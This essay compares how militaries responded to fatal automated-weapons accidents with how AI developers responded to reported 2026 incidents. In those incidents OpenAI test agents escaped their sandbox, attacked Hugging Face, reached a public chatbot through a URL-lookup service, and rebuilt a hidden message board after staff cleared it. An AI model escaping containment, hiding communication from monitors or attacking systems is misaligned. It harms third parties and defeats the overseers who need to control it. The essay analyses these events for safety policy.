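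An earlier robotaxi accident shows that blaming the operator does not always protect the machine. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, and Elish treats the safety driver as a likely "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber had disabled the car's standard automatic braking. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. By then Uber had sold its self-driving business.

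Regulators could stop a machine quickly but tended to do so only when public evidence made delay embarrassing. Whether the machine came back then depended on its commercial position. Airlines needed the 737 MAX and had built their schedules around it, while few people depended on Cruise. Few depended on SWORDS either, and it disappeared after a small trial, though it had killed no one and no regulator was involved.

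War has no outside authority that can call a halt, as CNAS points out. Stock exchanges can pause trading with automatic "circuit breakers" when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 these tripped more than 1,000 times. The armed forces have occasionally had something similar. The Air Force had aircraft to lose and did not own the missiles, so it acted much like a regulator when it withdrew the Army's permission to fire Patriots in April 2003.

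### What the cases cannot show

Eight fatal cases are very few. Suppose governments really cancelled 31 per cent of weapons after such accidents. The chance of seeing no cancellation in eight cases would be

0.69<sup>8</sup> = 0.05,

or about one in 20. Even if the eight were a random sample, they could not rule out a cancellation rate of nearly a third.

These cases are not a random sample, because most are American. The United States publishes more about its weapons than other countries do, and Sagan's archival research shows that dangerous incidents can stay hidden for decades even there.

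The sample also favours weapons that stayed in service longer. Suppose two types of missile each have one chance in 30 of a fatal accident in any year of service. If a government withdraws one after two years because it is too expensive and keeps the other for 30 years, the first has about a 7 per cent chance of killing somebody by mistake, and the second about 64 per cent. A collection of fatal accidents will therefore mostly involve weapons that governments already had strong reasons to keep, even if deaths do make governments more willing to cancel purchases.

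There are also too few cases to separate the five explanations, which tend to occur together. With Patriot, the crews took some of the blame, Iraqi missiles were a real threat, the repairs were cheaper than a new system, American officers ran the American inquiries, and the weapon probably saved lives. Only a few cases involve some of these explanations without the others. South Africa kept its guns although its inquiry blamed the equipment and it faced no air attack, so the low cost of repair is the most likely reason. The Sergeant York was cancelled even though it had a powerful army behind it and a threat to meet, but it also had a fault that nobody could cheaply repair and a tester the Army did not control.

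## What the record suggests about accidents with AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated computing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody died. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI*, an article for Infosecurity Magazine, that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" to itself and the world. People had argued for years, mostly by analogy with other disasters, about whether a warning shot would make companies and governments change course. The weapons cases are another analogy, which can be checked against the events of 2026.

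### The argument over warning shots

The hopeful view depends on what the accident reveals. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes people catching an AI model as it undermines security measures in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain. Catching one "would provide an adequate warning shot", because it would show that the model was both very capable and clearly misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). However, according to the discussion, such a model might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way, and milder misbehaviour would probably be less convincing.

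The best-known sceptical case is *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous. It treats COVID-19 as a practice run that governments failed. Soares had urged campaigners to seek a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to study them. He argues that this should have been easy compared with restraining AI, because the pandemic had killed tens of millions of people, the research had few backers, and governments often funded it themselves. Yet the campaigners had "been able to do approximately nothing".

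Some readers replied that governments had acted sensibly, or at least strongly, on other threats, by repairing computers before the year 2000, tracking asteroids and paying to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. One argued that the response depends on details such as how sudden the harm is, whether a remedy is ready, and whether decision-makers are personally in danger. Another put more hope in companies, and imagined an accident that "makes the leading AI labs decide to focus more on safety" without any new law. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of the earlier threats, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

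Soares's test has since turned out less badly than he expected. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was ready, so "approximately nothing" is no longer accurate. But the order is not a worldwide ban, and it came five years after the pandemic began. A similar delay could be disastrous with a technology that changes every few months.

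*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* raises a different objection, that an event persuades only people who have already worked out what it would mean. It argues that earlier warning shots failed because "even the experts didn't agree what was happening".

Experts disagreed about the Hugging Face attack too. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, judged it far more severe than any earlier misalignment incident on the public record. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that OpenAI had simply not restricted its agents properly, and that commentators panicked because they accepted the industry's story about the agents' power.

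The attack still changed some minds. In 2022 someone who replied to Soares ran a prediction market that gave a 7 per cent chance of a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. After the attack, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "a lot of people have grown far more alarmed" (Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). The 7 per cent estimate now looks low, although Mowshowitz does not say how many of these people were mainstream researchers.

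### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI stopped work twice, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first stop. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped using its most advanced models in research tasks where they could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI was responding both to the attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

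The company strengthened the barriers around its tests and extended its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, an ongoing commitment that goes further than a reminder to staff.

On 20 September another agent escaped. It was not allowed to use the internet, but it found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. Kahn concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the August repairs were inadequate. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

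This resembles the ten days between the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003, when commanders improvised a safeguard that failed to prevent the second. OpenAI's barriers failed again in September, but this time its monitors detected the escape. In July, by its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

In October OpenAI said it would train its frontier models without internet access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to EconoTimes, teams of its models now test the barriers by trying to escape, and a control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI did not claim that the barriers were impenetrable. It released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the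 same month.

Anthropic, a rival developer, delayed a training run without being prompted by an accident of its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November. The company put off pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were to protect the model better from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". OpenAI's troubles may have influenced the decision, but he did not say so.

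| Action | What prompted it | Outcome | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause, July–August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Suspension, redesign and change of use | Training resumed in part |
| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September–1 October | An agent's limited internet access | Suspension, redesign and change of use | Training resumed without live internet access |
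| Anthropic's delay, November–January | No incident | Suspension | Other research continued |

None of these was a cancellation. OpenAI made some changes to the model's training but mostly redesigned the environment around the model, which is more like fitting end-stops to a gun than building a different gun.

A pause can also have much less effect than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports. Six weeks is 42 days, so the effect is

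2 ÷ 42 = 0.05 to 3 ÷ 42 = 0.07,

or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The main reason is probably that research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and he favours a full pause, so he has a reason to find a partial one inadequate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can cost a company much of its lead and barely change when somebody builds a dangerous model.

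The same forecasters expected a larger effect from a measure that sounds smaller. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Unlike a single pause, the wait applies to every model, so the delays can add up.

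Governments have done less. By August, after incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office. No such bill appears to have become law by early December. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI cites the attack as a reason for governments to require stronger security from developers and from the businesses that use their models.

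California sued OpenAI on 16 November. It wants a court order requiring safeguards, and penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The state alleges at least 80 escapes. If each counted as one violation, the penalty would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people affected, and reach a much larger sum. The order would probably matter more, because OpenAI could not lift it when a pause became inconvenient.

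### Targeting software and civilian deaths

OpenAI's agents hurt nobody physically. For deaths, the closest recent cases involve software that helps armies choose targets.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, although the army knew that about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. At that rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence.

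The officers' accounts are good evidence that the army used Lavender, but they don't show how many civilians died because of its mistakes. The officers also said that commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one low-ranking militant. Those civilians would have died even if Lavender had identified the target correctly, because of the commanders' policy. Nobody has published an inquiry that separates deaths caused by that policy from deaths caused by Lavender's mistakes.

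The link is weaker still in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American newspapers reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed outdated information that still showed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base. Members of Congress asked whether the Pentagon's AI targeting system, Maven, had played a part. No published finding appears to show that it did. Even if people made the error, software that speeds up targeting would leave them less time to notice that information was out of date.

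The contracts have mostly grown. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract with the software company Palantir from $480 million to about $1.3 billion. In March 2026, weeks after the Minab strike, Reuters reported that the Pentagon was making Maven a permanent programme with stable funding.

Two contracts did change, but for reasons other than a targeting error. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to drop Anthropic as a supplier because the company would not allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic went to court.

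### Likenesses to the weapons cases

Governments kept automated weapons partly because they feared being without them, and AI developers reason the same way about their rivals. Amodei opposes a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland, whose group considers the danger extreme, would pause at once and use the time to negotiate with China. But if the talks failed, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without falling behind.

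Like armed forces, AI developers investigate themselves. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for employees to report problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. If staff disagree over whether to publish an incident, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the July attack, which is more than the U.S. Navy did after the Vincennes shootdown. But the groups examined only the week of 7 to 13 July, and neither could order a halt. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

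Blaming the crew after the weapons accidents helped to protect the machine, whereas blaming the AI for the Hugging Face attack could protect the people involved. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Cris Thomas, a security specialist, similarly told Infosecurity Magazine that the AI "didn't rent the servers, design the experiment, lower the guardrails". OpenAI has not relied entirely on the rogue AI explanation, since it admitted a gap in its controls after the September escape.

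AI developers also blame users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company argued in court that he had misused the product. It also introduced parental controls and kept ChatGPT on sale. In the weapons cases, too, the system was usually modified and kept in use.

The last similarity, and the most misleading, is that the faults were cheap to repair. OpenAI closed the September gap in 11 days, much as the Army corrected Patriot's clock with new software. But unlike a gun with a replacement pin, an AI agent can look for another route when a repair removes one. After OpenAI's staff unknowingly cleared the agents' hidden message board in early July, the agents set up another within days by a different method.

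### Differences from the weapons cases

A private developer can stop much faster than an army. OpenAI did not need a vote in Congress or an ally's consent to halt its training runs. But its product brings in money, and a more capable product usually brings in more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, observed that nuclear bombs "did not produce streams of gold", which made it easier for governments to limit them. Patriot likewise costs the Army money, whereas a company that gives up a model loses income, possibly to its competitors.

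OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence of what it would do after a serious accident with ChatGPT, because it had not released the models that escaped in 2026 and no customer relied on them. In the weapons cases too, programmes were easiest to stop before anyone depended on them. More than a billion people use AI, so withdrawing a released model affects far more customers than withdrawing a missile. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an older model that critics had faulted for flattering people, and so many users objected that it brought the model back within days.

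Courts matter more for AI than for automated weapons. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by families of people killed on Flight 655 against the United States and companies that helped build Aegis, because American law bars most claims that arise from combat. AI companies have no such general protection. Character.AI, which offers conversations with artificial characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 after parents sued over their children's deaths. It settled several of these cases in January 2026. The ban changed how the product was used and lost the company an entire group of customers. Few armed forces have accepted a comparable change after an accident.

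AI models are also replaced quickly, so a developer can apply a lesson to a new model within months. Patriot crews waited at least 14 years for a better way to recognise friendly aircraft. This speed is a strong reason to expect better repairs, but safety evidence about one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document safety before continuing a frontier training run, but it treats aviation's rigour as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

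The most important difference is that some AI failures might be impossible to recover from. A faulty Patriot battery runs out of missiles, but people might be unable to switch off a highly capable model that had escaped and copied itself.

Some invented numbers show why this matters so much. Suppose nine serious AI failures in ten are warnings and one is unrecoverable, and that a warning leads to sufficient changes one time in three. At each failure there is then a 0.3 chance of sufficient change, a 0.1 chance of disaster and a 0.6 chance that things carry on until the next failure. The chance that people eventually make the changes in time is

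0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

If warnings worked only one time in ten, the chance of success would fall to 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.47. If the first warning were the only one, as Cotra fears, the chance would be 0.3 even with the better response. Several wasted warnings are tolerable if more will follow, so people who agree about how governments behave can still disagree about how much hope to place in warning shots if they expect different numbers of them.

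### What the weapons record can support

The weapons cases suggest that an owner who depends on a machine will probably stop using it for a while after an accident, repair it and then use it again. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. The number of deaths will probably predict the response poorly, as it did with the weapons.

Some accidents have changed how the military uses or tests weapons. The Army stopped using Patriot's automatic mode, and the Navy still makes munitions pass a fire test because of the fire on the Forrestal. But there are too few cases to estimate how often AI developers will abandon dangerous models, and none involved a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

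People who hope an AI accident would serve as a warning can reply that every army in these cases faced an enemy, and that the dead were usually foreigners, allies or a few of its own soldiers. A large AI accident could threaten the decision-makers' own voters, customers and families. OpenAI halted its most advanced work when nobody had died and no regulator had ordered it to, so it might do far more after a fatal accident.

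Sceptics can answer that OpenAI stopped at the stage when stopping is least disruptive, and started again within weeks. The armies also made real repairs, and their commanders believed in them. An inadequate repair to a missile battery led to one more airman's death. If people could not recover from losing control of an AI system, its developer might get no chance to find out that its repair was inadequate.

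Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York gun after independent testers evaluated it, which suggests a way to stop a dangerous project before an accident happens. Amodei now proposes something similar for AI, with compulsory outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies and a government able to block training or release. Lifland, who disagrees with him about much else, supports all of these measures. But the gun worked badly, whereas an AI model that testers found dangerous might work extremely well, and none of the weapons cases shows a government giving up a highly effective machine because testers found it dangerous.
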